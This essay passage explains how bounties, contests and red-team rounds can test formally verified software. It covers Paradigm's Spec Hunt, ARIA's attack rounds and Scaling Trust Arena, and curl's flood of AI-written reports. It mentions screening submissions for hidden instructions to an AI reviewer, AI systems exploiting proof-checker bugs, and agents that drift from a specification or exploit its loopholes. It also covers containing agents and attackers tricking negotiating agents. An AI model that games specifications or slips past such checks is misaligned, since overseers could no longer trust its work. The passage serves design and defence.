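Each kind needs its own evidence and judge. The payments in the table are suggestions and assume a sponsor whose top rate is £100,000.

| Counterexample | Evidence | Judge | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof | A file in which the checker accepts an absurd statement, such as 0 = 1 | A computer running the agreed version of the checker | £20,000, or £100,000 if the pump's own proof is invalid |
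| Weak specification | A behaviour that provably meets the specification, and the reason it is unacceptable | Users, who do not know who sent the report | Up to £100,000, depending on the harm |
| Failed assumption | Measurements from real equipment that contradict the assumption | An engineer who repeats the measurements | £5,000 to £50,000, depending on how often it would happen |
| Unproved part | An input that makes the released system fail | An automatic test, then a developer who rates the severity | £500 to £5,000 |

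Once developers repair a faulty checker, a proof that doesn't rely on the fault will normally pass again, so finding the fault merits full payment only if the pump's proof fails the repaired checker. Finding a weak specification deserves the top rate because further proving would not reveal the weakness.

The lowest rates are close to those of ordinary bug bounties. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer program, paid about $500 for a minor security flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gave these figures in a post that preceded *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (January 2026).

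Some reports will fit two categories. For example, if unproved code passes the controller an old gauge reading, an unproved part has broken and an assumption has failed. The simplest rule is to pay the higher rate, because arguing about the category takes up both sides' time without improving safety.

### Where proved systems have failed

A sponsor has good reason to pay for more than false proofs, even though a computer can judge those. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing the systems for more than eight months.

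Eleven bugs were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server lost data because its recovery code treated a file that temporarily failed to open as a missing file. Another system could give users wrong results when the network delivered a message twice, because it was designed for a reliable network. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang.

Three bugs were in the tools around the checker. Two made the tools report success even when the checker had crashed or been interrupted, and the third stopped the checker from running. The last two bugs were in specifications. One system's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines of code to switch off the protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification.

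A contract that paid only for false proofs would therefore have covered at most two of the 16 bugs, and none if it required a fault in the core of the checker. The sample is small and the systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also left the core of the checker out of their study, so finding no bugs there is weak evidence that it had none.

They searched hard for errors in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on their data, and found none. Four comparable systems without proofs had 12 such errors in a year of bug reports. A single mistake can make unproved code fail, but a proved part fails only if the code contains a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or the checker, hides it.

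*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar pattern in 2026. Ten AI agents had written a compression library and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Another AI agent then tested the library with the proofs removed, without being told that the code was verified. In 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the library's own code. It found one in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and a way to crash an unproved part of the library that reads archive files.

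The error in the Lean runtime is a failed assumption, since every proof about a Lean program assumes the runtime is correct. The compression theorem could also be a weak specification on its own, because a library that left all data uncompressed would satisfy it.

Proof checkers can accept false proofs. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, describes a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, that appeared on 25 July 2026. Lean's checker and an independent checker, Nanoda, both accepted it. Three days later another researcher traced the result to a bug in Lean's checker, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day. He said "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs.

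Brossard concludes that checking the proof a second time was not enough. But according to the Lean (2026) release notes, the second checker, Nanoda, did not have the same bug as the first. The proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda, which its developers had only recently fixed. A second checker is still worth having if the organiser keeps it up to date, although a determined attacker can look for a bug in each one. The contract should name the exact versions of both checkers.

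Fonseca and colleagues also built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. An organiser should run tests like these before opening a bounty, to avoid paying hunters for bugs that automated tests could have found quickly. Stenberg gives the same advice from his experience with curl and suggests starting with low payments and raising them later.

### Paradigm's Spec Hunt

In 2026 the investment firm Paradigm opened a contest to find errors in a specification of Solidity, the most popular language for smart contracts. Paradigm is building a Solidity compiler called Solidus, with a proof that each compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, the proof requires a formal semantics, a mathematical description of what any Solidity program does when it runs. Solidity had none, so Paradigm produced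 one in Lean.

AI agents wrote all the code for Solidus in about 1,700 hours of running time, which would have cost roughly $150,000 at list prices. People still had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable. Paradigm expected the semantics to contain many undetected errors and invited the public to find them.

The rules in Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* work as follows:

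1. An entrant submits one file containing a Solidity program and a note of which function to call, with which inputs.
2. An automatic filter rejects programs that use excluded features. Another looks for hidden instructions to the AI reviewer.
3. The organiser's software runs the program with the ordinary compiler and with the formal semantics. It compares whether the call succeeded, what it returned, which errors and log entries it produced, and what it stored.
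4. If the results differ, an AI agent finds the cause and repairs the semantics, or passes the case to a person.
5. The entrant gets one point if the cause is new.

For example, suppose a program adds 1 to 255 in a number type whose maximum is 255. Solidity normally stops with an error. If the formal semantics returned 0, the entrant would have found what Paradigm calls a soundness gap, meaning a wrong result. If the semantics rejected the program, it would be a coverage gap. In either case, the organiser measures Solidity's result and the semantics' result itself, so the entrant's explanation does not affect the verdict.

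Entrants could easily disguise one error as fifty by changing the surrounding program. Paradigm counts a submission as a duplicate if the fix for an earlier one also resolves it, and checks this by running each submission against the latest repaired version. In *solidity-lean divergence*, Robinson (2026) submitted a program whose error earlier repairs had already fixed, and the reviewer rejected it as a duplicate 14 minutes later.

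By October 2026, the ten leading entrants in Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* had 252 confirmed findings from 944 attempts, according to its leaderboard. The contest awards points but no prize money. The success rate of about one in four is high, probably largely because entrants can test their programs against both systems before submitting. One of the ten was Dan Robinson of Paradigm. That does no harm in a contest for points, but a paid bounty should exclude insiders.

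The results show that the first version of the semantics described a slightly different language from the one programmers use, but the total does not show how many errors remain. An organiser could learn more by tracking the number of attempts per new finding, which should rise as errors become scarce.

Paradigm could automate the judging because the ordinary Solidity compiler supplies a reference answer for every program. *Towards Understanding the Bugs in Solidity Compiler* (2024) studies the compiler's own errors, which a semantics that matched the compiler perfectly would reproduce. Someone predicting how a program will run needs those errors reproduced, but the resulting behaviour may not be what the programmer wanted. For a water tank or a power grid, no existing program defines the right behaviour, so users have to judge.

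The repairs also need checking, because an agent usually writes them in the Spec Hunt, and Paradigm warns that agents left to decide on changes to a specification tend to drift from its purpose or exploit loopholes. Comparison with the real compiler reduces this risk, but an agent could still correct the specification for the reported program without fixing the underlying error. Rerunning all earlier submissions and some new variants after each repair would expose this.

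A companion contest asks entrants to make compiled programs cheaper to run. Solidus initially produced programs almost three times as long as the ordinary compiler's, so there is much room for improvement. Paradigm lets entrants rewrite any part of the compiler as long as a fixed theorem about its correctness still passes, and describes the theorem as "the only referee". It acknowledges that entrants could cheat by exploiting any gap in what the theorem covers. The theorem relies on formal descriptions of an intermediate language and of the machine that runs the programs, and the Spec Hunt does not directly test these descriptions. An organiser who uses a theorem to judge entries should first offer a bounty for flaws in everything the theorem relies on.

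### Paying for a claim that survives

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would pay the defenders if nobody found a counterexample. The defenders' programs would have to tell pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture, and a program would lose if it confidently gave the wrong answer even once. At least three people would have to agree that the picture clearly showed a bird or a bicycle, and a defender who disagreed could appeal to a review board.

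Half of the prize money would go to the first program to survive 90 days of attacks, and the other half would fund small prizes for attackers. The organisers could not afford a prize on every program, so a board would choose the most promising programs. A team could also fund the attackers' prize for its own program, and would get the money back if nobody won it.

Entrants had to solve a warm-up with three fixed kinds of attack before this contest would open. The first team to claim success submitted its program in December 2019, more than a year after the warm-up began. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page, has an April 2020 notice that the organisers were checking this entry and preparing the full contest. The notice was still there in 2024, and nobody had changed the project's files since September 2020, so the full contest seems never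 to have opened. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later contest on similar attacks, but its purpose was to find stronger attacks.

A sponsor should therefore not make the start of a bounty depend on a research breakthrough. The plan to reward 90 days without a successful attack could also reward a program that isn't robust, because the attackers' prizes may be too small to attract a serious attempt.

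### What an unclaimed bounty proves

If 100 claimed guarantees each carry a bounty and 50 of the guarantees are flawed, hunters who find 80% of the flaws will claim 40 bounties and leave 60 unclaimed. Ten of those 60 guarantees are flawed, so a guarantee with an unclaimed bounty has about a 17% chance of being flawed. If hunters find only 20% of the flaws, 90 bounties remain unclaimed and 40 of those guarantees are flawed, so the chance is about 44%.

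In general, if p is the initial probability of a flaw and d is the chance that hunters would find and report it, then:

P(flaw, given no report) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

How much an unclaimed bounty should raise confidence also depends on how likely a flaw was beforehand. A large system with many untested assumptions might have a 95% chance of containing a flaw. If hunters had an 80% chance of finding an existing flaw but reported none, that probability would fall only to 79%.

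The formula counts only flaws that hunters report. Someone who finds a serious flaw may prefer to sell it elsewhere or exploit it. If hunters find 80% of flaws but report only half of those, d is 40%, and receiving no reports lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to only about 38%.

A sponsor rarely knows d but can estimate it by planting flaws. The organiser could publish ten versions of a system, each with a different planted flaw, and pay for these as it would for real ones. If hunters find eight, d may be near 80% for flaws of that kind. As with hidden mutants, the planted flaws have to resemble real mistakes, and ten are too few for a precise estimate. The organiser should also ask hunters to record where and how long they searched, and pay a little for the record even if they find nothing.

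Whether bounty hunters search for a counterexample depends on the expected prize and the cost of searching. Suppose the bounty is £100,000 and a serious attempt costs £30,000. A hunter might estimate a 50% chance that a flaw exists, a 40% chance of finding it if it does, and a 50% chance of reporting it first, which gives a 10% chance of winning. The expected prize is £10,000, so the hunter would lose £20,000 on average. To break even, the hunter would need a bounty of £300,000 or a 30% chance of winning.

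Some people will search anyway, out of curiosity or for reputation, as the Spec Hunt showed. The most successful hunter in curl's programme, Harry Sintonen, earned $29,620 for 25 reports in about five and a half years, or roughly $5,400 a year, which is too little for an expert to live on. But a sponsor cannot count on finding such people for an obscure system, and an unclaimed £100,000 bounty may look impressive even if nobody spent a day looking for a counterexample. If the lack of claims has to count as evidence, it is better to pay some attackers for their time, as with a contracted red team, and keep the bounty as a bonus.

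AI tools make searching cheaper. If the same attempt costs £5,000, the hunter gains £5,000 on average, so serious work becomes worthwhile. But careless work becomes worthwhile too. A report that costs £1 to generate and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning £100,000 brings in £10 on average, even though it is almost certainly wrong.

### Floods of reports

curl's bounty shows what happens when worthless reports cost almost nothing to write. From April 2019 it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed security flaws, and Stenberg had called it a great success. For several years, more than 15% of reports turned out to describe real security flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, because of a surge in poor AI-written reports and worse reports from people as well. In January 2026 the project received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an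 open source project*. Stenberg ended the bounty at the end of that month to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

The main burden was on the reviewers' time. Each report occupied three or four people for about half an hour, and sometimes for up to three hours. The team therefore spent at least 10 person-hours per real flaw when 15% of reports were real, and at least 30 when 5% were. Most of the reviewers did not work on curl full time and might have only three hours a week for it.

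In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg says that by April the worthless reports had stopped and the share of reports that described real flaws was back to 15–16%. Hunters used AI for almost every report and sent about twice as many as in 2025. Ending the bounty may have helped, but it was probably not the main cause. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better tools.

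Valid reports also overwhelmed the curl team. In *The pressure* (Willison, 2026), Stenberg says the project was receiving more than one report a day by May, four to five times the rate in 2024. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its developers could rest. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announces that the release planned for 14 October will fix 22 flaws, one of them serious. A sponsor therefore has to plan for many true reports as well as false ones.

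Stenberg's attempts to keep out bad reports mostly failed. According to LWN, he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Such rules are meant to establish who wrote a report, which matters much less than whether it is correct.

A better remedy is to make a computer reject bad reports before a person sees them. Even during the worst months, curl had no such trouble with proposed changes to its code, because about 200 automatic checks had to pass before anyone spent time on them. The Spec Hunt applies the same idea to bug reports. A bounty on a guarantee can do so for three of the four kinds of counterexample:

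- For a false proof, the organiser's computer runs the checker on the file.
- For a weak specification, the hunter includes a machine-checked proof that the specification accepts the behaviour. Only then do users have to judge it.
- For an unproved part, a script runs the input on a clean copy of the system.

There is no such test for a failed assumption about physical equipment, so the organiser could ask for a refundable deposit. With a deposit of £100, the sender of the £1 report above would lose about £91 on average. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because international payments and refunds are troublesome and a fee would deter some honest people. These are strong objections for a volunteer project, but a sponsor that pays large prizes already has to handle international payments, and it can waive the deposit for anyone who has sent a valid report before.

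None of this reduces the number of true reports. To handle them, the organiser can accept reports only during fixed periods, pay once for each underlying cause, and hire enough reviewers for the busiest weeks. It should also set aside money for repairs, because a leaked list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would make the system less safe.

### Disputes over scope

Bounty hunters and developers will disagree about what counts as a counterexample. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the specification that allowed repeated requests, the developers confirmed the facts but denied that it was a bug. As they understood the property they had proved, a separate part of the system could remove the repeats. They already knew about the omission and responded by adding a comment to explain it. The researchers still counted it as a bug, because most programs that use such a system are written on the assumption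 that it will carry out each request only once.

Both positions are reasonable, so a judge could not settle the dispute by reading the theorem. The remedy is to publish a short description of what users may rely on along with the formal claim. The hunter would have won if the description had included "each request takes effect exactly once", but would have had nothing to report if it had required users to remove repeats themselves. If the description doesn't cover a case, the sponsor could pay half the normal rate and add the missing sentence to prevent the same dispute from recurring.

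A list of exclusions prevents many other disputes. Paradigm's list covers features that the semantics deliberately leaves out, such as the amount of computation a program uses. For cases that remain unclear, Brown and colleagues planned a review board whose members could not win prizes and would step aside if they had worked with an entrant. A paid bounty also needs a board independent of the sponsor, because the sponsor saves money each time it rejects a report.

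The rule about duplicates can also cause disputes. Suppose two hunters report different errors in how a semantics handles addition, and the developer rewrites all of addition to fix the first. The second report no longer reproduces, so under Paradigm's rule it earns nothing. This hardly matters when the prize is a point, but when it is money, the organiser should test each report against the version that was public when the hunter sent it, and have someone other than the developer decide whether two reports share a cause.

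### Claims that nothing can refute

A developer can also avoid paying by claiming almost nothing. For example, it could guarantee that "the tank never overflows as long as every component behaves as modelled". If the tank overflows, the developer can always reply that some component did not behave as modelled. The bounty would never be claimed, and the developer could advertise that fact.

The opposite can happen in marketing, where a broad claim may rest on a narrow proof. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen, which advertises its encryption library as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software says that within two days it sent the company four proposed fixes, some of them for security vulnerabilities. This is a critic's account, but it illustrates how a bounty limited to the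 theorem might not cover flaws that affect buyers, who read the advertisement.

Three conditions would keep such claims out of a bounty programme. The developer must name a complete product that people can run, and the bounty must cover the product as advertised. Each assumption must include a measurement that could show it to be false, such as "the gauge is never more than 10 litres out in a year of normal use", and hunters are paid if they show that an assumption is false. The product must also do a minimum amount of useful work. Brown and colleagues similarly excluded any program that declined to answer for more than a fifth of ordinary pictures.

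Before the bounty opens, the organiser can ask the developer to write four imaginary reports that would win the prize, one for each kind of counterexample. If the developer cannot think of any, the claim is not worth testing. For the pump, one report might describe a gauge that sticks after a frost and include a week of readings as evidence.

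## Repeated rounds of building, proving and attacking

In each round, a blue team builds a system and proves that it meets a specification, an independent red team tries to break it, and the organiser then sets a new target. Paying the red team for its time avoids a weakness of bounties, whose sponsors may never learn whether anyone tried to claim them. This format combines the other three because the blue team generates verified code, the target may be a gatekeeper, and every successful attack is a counterexample.

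ARIA adopted this format for its 2026 cybersecurity call because a system with a valid proof may still have gaps in its specification, threat model or assumptions.

### The HACMS precedent

DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested verified systems this way in its HACMS programme from 2012 to 2017. Teams in the programme built formally verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert red teams could not break it, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). Ammann directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which includes the cybersecurity call.

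The result is encouraging because the software controlled real vehicles. But Ammann and ARIA cite it to promote their own programme, and neither says what access the attackers had or how long they worked. Resisting attackers who have the source code and already control one of the onboard computers is a much stronger result than resisting attackers who have only a radio. A sponsor that wants others to learn from its tests should publish what the attackers could see, what they controlled at the start, how much time they had and what would have counted as a successful attack.

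### A round under ARIA's rules

Each of ARIA's rounds lasts eight weeks:

- Weeks 1–6: The blue team declares a specification and a threat model, builds a component and proves it correct. The red team can view all of this work and prepares its attacks.
- Week 7: The red team attacks. It reports what it tried and what happened, and supplies whatever others need to reproduce a successful break.
- Week 8: The blue team studies the report, looks for ways to improve its methods and agrees the next target with ARIA.

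One of ARIA's example targets is the control plane for a private network built on WireGuard, the program whose handshake Galois is trying to verify. A control plane decides which devices may connect to which others, and sends each device the keys and settings it needs. The specification is that only authorised devices can learn about or reach others on the network, even as devices join, change keys and lose access. The attacker may tamper with the control plane's messages, try to enrol an unauthorised device, or take over a legitimate device and exploit out-of-date settings.

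Suppose the blue team proves that once an administrator revokes a device's access, the control plane leaves that device out of all new settings. The red team then revokes a laptop's access while a file server is out of contact with the control plane. The server still has its old settings, so the laptop can connect to it. The proof is valid, but it covers only the settings that the control plane sends. Since the threat model includes out-of-date settings, this counts as a break. The blue team could then make all settings expire after ten minutes and prove that a revoked device loses access within that time.

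If the red team instead tricked the company's identity service into approving a false user, the guarantee would still stand, because ARIA's example assumes that the service is trustworthy.

AI has made it more plausible to do work in six weeks that used to take years. Google DeepMind recently spent four weeks verifying parts of the encryption protocol used by the messaging app Signal, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. But DeepMind has far more resources than ARIA's teams of two to four people, and it verified existing software instead of building something new.

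The project also shows why a red team shouldn't spend its week reading proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. A proof checker can check these lines while the attackers concentrate on the specification, the assumptions and the places where the verified part meets other software. ARIA therefore doesn't want penetration-testing firms that don't seriously engage with formal methods.

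Giving the red team a full view of the work means it doesn't have to spend the attack week learning how the system operates. Real attackers will be able to study much of the same material, because ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, though the teams keep ownership of the software. Red team members who follow the blue team's reasoning for six weeks may adopt its assumptions, so an organiser could keep one or two of them away from the project until the attack begins.

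ARIA will not appoint the same organisation as both a blue team and the red team. Blue teams receive research funding, while the red team works under a service contract that ties payments to its deliverables in each round. Paying for reports gives the red team no reason to exaggerate a flaw, but also little reason to keep looking once the obvious attacks have failed. A bonus for each break would help, as long as someone outside the red team confirms the break.

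### Scoring a round

ARIA lists nine criteria for judging a blue team. Software can help assess most of them, but all nine need human judgement. The table shows one way a contest organiser could divide the work between software and human judges.

| Criterion | What a machine can score | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the target | Little | How much harm a secure version would prevent |
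| Precision and completeness of the specification | The shares of correct behaviours accepted and wrong ones rejected | Whether the tests cover what users care about |
| Realism of the threat model | Little | Whether real attackers have other ways in |
| Strength of the formal claim | Whether the checker accepts a proof of the published theorem | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Clarity about what remains unproved | A list of axioms and unproved code | Whether the remaining assumptions are reasonable |
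| Performance under attack | Whether an attack works on a clean copy | How serious it is and whether the threat model covers it |
| Contribution of AI | Hours of human work and cost of computing | What the team could have done without AI |
| Practicality | Speed, compatibility and whether the proof can be repaired after a small change | Whether an operator could maintain the system |
| Path to adoption | Little before anyone deploys it | Whether the plan and partners are credible |

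ARIA publishes no weights for these criteria. A funder that meets its teams every eight weeks can manage without them, but a contest with prizes needs firmer rules. It could use the machine's results as entry conditions and have a panel rank the entries that pass.

A blue team can lower the number of successful attacks by promising less, so this score is less objective than it looks. In the WireGuard example, a team that excluded out-of-date settings from its threat model would have had no break to report. The panel should therefore score each threat model before the attack begins, when nobody knows which exclusions will help the blue team.

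### The eight funded projects

ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams, but it is now backing eight research projects in software and hardware. According to ARIA, their aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Its programme overview does not name the teams or the red-team partner.

The call describes one way to contain AI agents, in which each agent would run in a separate compartment and receive unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network addresses it may use. An attacker could still trick the agent into misbehaving, but the agent could use only what its tokens allow. The proof would have to cover only the software that enforces these limits, not the AI model.

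No results from the first round were due by early October 2026. If the projects started on 1 September as planned, the first attack week begins on 13 October and the first review ends two weeks later. ARIA plans a workshop after three rounds, which would be around mid-February 2027, and the programme ends in November 2027. ARIA wants the red team's reports to be clear enough to serve as an external record, but its call requires only the specifications and proofs to be published. A sponsor that wants outsiders to trust its results should also publish the attack reports, once the teams have fixed the flaws.

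### The Scaling Trust Arena

ARIA is also preparing an open competition, the Scaling Trust Arena, to test how securely AI agents deal with one another. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March, sets out the original design. In each challenge, several agents interact live, each with a task and a set of security policies to follow. For example, an agent might have to buy a machine part cheaply without revealing the most its owner would pay.

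Ordinary entrants would earn points for usefulness (how well they complete the task) and security (how well they respect the policies). Red-team entrants would have only one aim, to make other agents break their policies. ARIA wants to plot usefulness and security on the same graph instead of combining them into one score, because an agent that never communicates leaks nothing but is useless. It also plans to measure the cost of completing a task and how well an agent performs across different challenges.

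The Arena can test behaviour that is hard to specify formally. The buying agent could reveal its owner's limit without stating it, for instance by raising its offer steadily to £900 and then refusing to go higher. A formal ban on every such hint might make negotiation impossible. The agent's behaviour also depends on strangers' agents, which its developers cannot model in advance. The Arena rewards red teams for finding weaknesses, so they have a reason to try approaches the developers never considered.

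Proofs and the Arena could complement each other. Another example target in ARIA's cybersecurity call is a system that sends every output of an AI model through a fixed series of checks. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks recognise every harmful output. Attackers in the Arena could search for harmful outputs that the checks miss, although they could not rule out attacks that nobody tried.

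ARIA originally planned to launch a digital arena in October 2026 and add simulations and physical equipment later. According to *Scaling Trust*, the arena will now be a physical space in Britain, due to open in early 2027. AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, where they will trade, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA is building the arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and has published an initial specification for comment. The physical setting should make the test more realistic, but physical sessions will probably take longer than digital ones, so each agent may face fewer attacks.

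### A competition in defensive hardening

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* (2026), a post advising philanthropists on how to protect software before AI-assisted crime overwhelms it, proposes a competition aimed more directly at verified software. It would be a defensive version of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked and repaired software. Blue teams could build increasingly secure sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted programs) while red teams tried to break out of them.

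The post recommends a format closer to a benchmark with a public leaderboard than to a sporting event, because such a format should attract AI companies. Some excellent teams entered DARPA's contests, but security companies had little reason to invest heavily in winning. AI companies might spend far more if success in defence also helped them compete with each other.

Sandboxes are a good target because their main requirement is short. One commenter suggested "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it". The organiser doesn't have to specify everything the operating system should do. A sandbox that runs nothing would satisfy this requirement, so a contest should also require the sandbox to run a fixed collection of ordinary programs at a reasonable speed. Later rounds could add requirements, such as stopping programs from reading private files or sending data over the network.

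The post is much less optimistic about having AI write verified replacements for existing software. Much of what this software should do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports, so an AI agent may not know which behaviour to preserve. Adam Chlipala, a formal-methods researcher, replied that this will matter less in the long term, because AI will be able to redesign whole systems whose purpose is easier to state. He may be right, but a contest that starts soon should choose components that already have a clear purpose.

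A leaderboard needs stable tasks, but red teams keep finding reasons to change them. The organiser could make each successful escape a permanent test that every later sandbox must pass, and rerun older entries on it. This would keep the leaderboard up to date without restarting it each round.

### When one week of attack is too short

If a red team of ten attacks five systems in a five-day week, each system gets 10 person-days of attack, while a blue team of four has 120 person-days to build it. ARIA expected its red team to handle three to five blue teams at once. If the red team had to attack all eight projects in the same week, each would get just over six person-days. By comparison, Fonseca and colleagues spent over eight months finding 16 bugs in three verified systems.

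If attackers are equally likely to find a flaw at any moment, and they take T weeks on average, the probability that they find it within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/T). A flaw that takes ten weeks to find on average has only about a 10% chance of being found in one week. After a year of continuous attack, the chance is over 99%.

ARIA can reply that the red team has six weeks to prepare and that AI makes attacks much faster. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them high-severity. But Firefox is much larger than the components ARIA has in mind, and most of it has no proof, so this rate is weak evidence of how quickly AI would find vulnerabilities in verified software.

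A better remedy is to keep attacking after the week is over. The organiser can keep a copy of each finished system online, let the red team return to it in later rounds and open a public bounty on it. Until several months have passed, the organiser should claim only that the system survived a one-week attack.

### Blind spots of a single red team

A single red team can apply the same standard to every system and notice mistakes that several blue teams share. ARIA wants the red team to advise on these patterns. But the targets may range from network software to compilers and cryptographic libraries, and a team that knows networks well may miss a flaw in a compiler.

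The organiser could hire a second red team for some of the systems, have both teams work separately, and compare their results to estimate roughly how many flaws remain. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. For example, if one team finds six flaws, the other finds four, and three are the same, the estimated total is eight. The teams have found seven different flaws between them, so about one remains.

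This estimate assumes that the teams find flaws independently, which is unlikely if they use the same AI model. The Cyberpocalypse post repeats a third-hand report that when one seller of software vulnerabilities finds a new flaw, a dozen others often find it within a day or two, because they use the same models in similar ways. If both red teams find only the flaws that one model can recognise, their findings will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. The second team should therefore use different models and methods. When neither team finds anything, the formula gives no estimate, and planting known flaws is a better way to test the teams' abilities.

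Red teams should also attack the verification tools, which can have soundness bugs that let them accept something false. The post reports that a search using an AI model found confirmed soundness bugs in four of five popular tools. ARIA includes a verified proof checker among its example targets for this reason.

### Comparing rounds with different targets

If red teams break five systems in one round and two in the next, the blue teams may have improved, or the later targets may have been easier to secure. Keeping the same target would make the results comparable, but AI could soon make it too easy, which is why ARIA resets its targets.

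The organiser can add a small fixed test to every round. The Indian Express reports that when DeepMind applied its method to older versions of Signal's protocol, it could not verify them and identified security flaws that developers had already found and fixed. A contest could keep a private collection of flawed programs and their repaired versions. A blue team's method should verify only the repaired versions, and a red team should find the flaws in the others.

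ARIA's plan for the Arena includes a similar reference point. ARIA intends to enter its own baseline agent and red team, record the state of the competition every quarter, and then add or retire challenges. Suppose that attacks on an unchanged baseline agent succeed 30% of the time in one quarter and 60% in the next, while attacks on the leading agent succeed 10% of the time in both. The leading agent probably improved, because its rate stayed the same while attacks became more effective against the baseline. For this comparison, the organiser has to keep some challenges the same in both quarters.

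### Grants and outside entrants

ARIA chooses blue teams from proposals of up to five pages, before the teams have built their systems, so it could easily reject a little-known group with a better method. ARIA now accepts applications on a rolling basis and reviews them every quarter, so teams can apply after the first round. But it expects to fund only a few teams this way, and it still selects them from proposals.

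Grants do have advantages for this format. A small team can afford the computing it needs without first winning a prize, and the organiser can make it a condition of the grant that the red team may watch the work. An open contest with hundreds of entries could not have experts attack each one for a week.

A sponsor can combine funded teams with open entry. It can publish each specification at the start of a round, let anyone submit a program and proof, and keep the funded teams' proofs private until the round ends. Automatic checks would reject most failed entries at little cost. The red team could then attack the best outside entry along with the funded ones, and if that entry withstands the attacks well, the sponsor could fund its developers in the next round.

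## How to limit misuse of a challenge and its results

A red team's report describes flaws that the developer can repair but that other readers could exploit. All four formats produce something that people could misuse, so a sponsor has to decide before launch who will receive each result and when.

### What each format could give away

Counterexample bounties and attack rounds carry the most immediate risk. If a participant finds a message that gets past a login server without valid credentials, the same message will work on every copy of that server until its owners install a fix. Some counterexamples are less dangerous. One that exposes a weak specification does no direct harm if no program in use has the flaw that the specification permits. But a bug in a proof checker casts doubt on every guarantee that relied on it.

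A gatekeeper contest needs a world model, and an accurate model of a real power grid shows where the grid is weak. To build a shield, an entrant lists every state from which a blackout is unavoidable, and an attacker could use that list to plan an attack. More accurate models increase this risk because they include operators' knowledge of their own equipment, which ARIA calls essential to getting specifications right.

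In biology and chemistry, the specification itself can be hazardous, because a precise description of what a machine must not make also shows a reader what to make. Nobody can take back that knowledge once it leaks, whereas developers can repair a leaked software flaw. This risk matters to existing programmes, since HASH has applied ARIA's methods to chemical and biological systems.

Verified code generation rarely exposes a particular target. The worry there is that better proof search and programming make AI more capable in general.

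### The dispute over capability gains

In December 2024, the AI for Math Fund offered $9.2 million for open-source tools and datasets that combine AI with mathematics. Constantin's *AI for Math Fund announcement* (2024) encouraged people working on formal verification tools to apply. Critics replied that such funding draws mathematically gifted people, especially those who think little about the risks, into making AI more capable. They considered guaranteed-safe AI too speculative to justify this. One critic would have preferred to develop the safety guarantees first and add AI's mathematical abilities whenever they arrived.

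Defenders acknowledged some risk but answered that closely related methods already provide assurance in practice. They also argued that guarantees for AI cannot be developed without some progress in AI, and that the rival plans for controlling very capable AI are even more speculative.

The defenders are right about chips and aircraft controllers, but those uses don't show that proofs can control an AI system more capable than its makers. A commenter made a similar point about a proposal by Rajarshi, a mathematician who wants to pay people to write formal proofs as AI training data. The commenter thought the proposal dealt with risks from "AI being dumb rather than AI being smart", and asked what anyone would use a proof-writing AI for. One use would be to verify the software that confines an AI agent to permitted files and tools. A proof about that software holds however capable the agent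 is, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

Whether the critics are right about a particular challenge depends on who gains from its outputs.

| Format | Main outputs | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code generation | Proof-writing methods, task sets, verified programs | AI companies first, then users of the programs |
| Gatekeepers | Gatekeepers and world models | Operators, and companies that sell AI controllers |
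| Counterexample bounties | Attacks and corrected specifications | Developers and users, or attackers if reports leak |
| Repeated rounds | Verified components, attack tools and reports | Users of the components, and both attackers and defenders from the tools |

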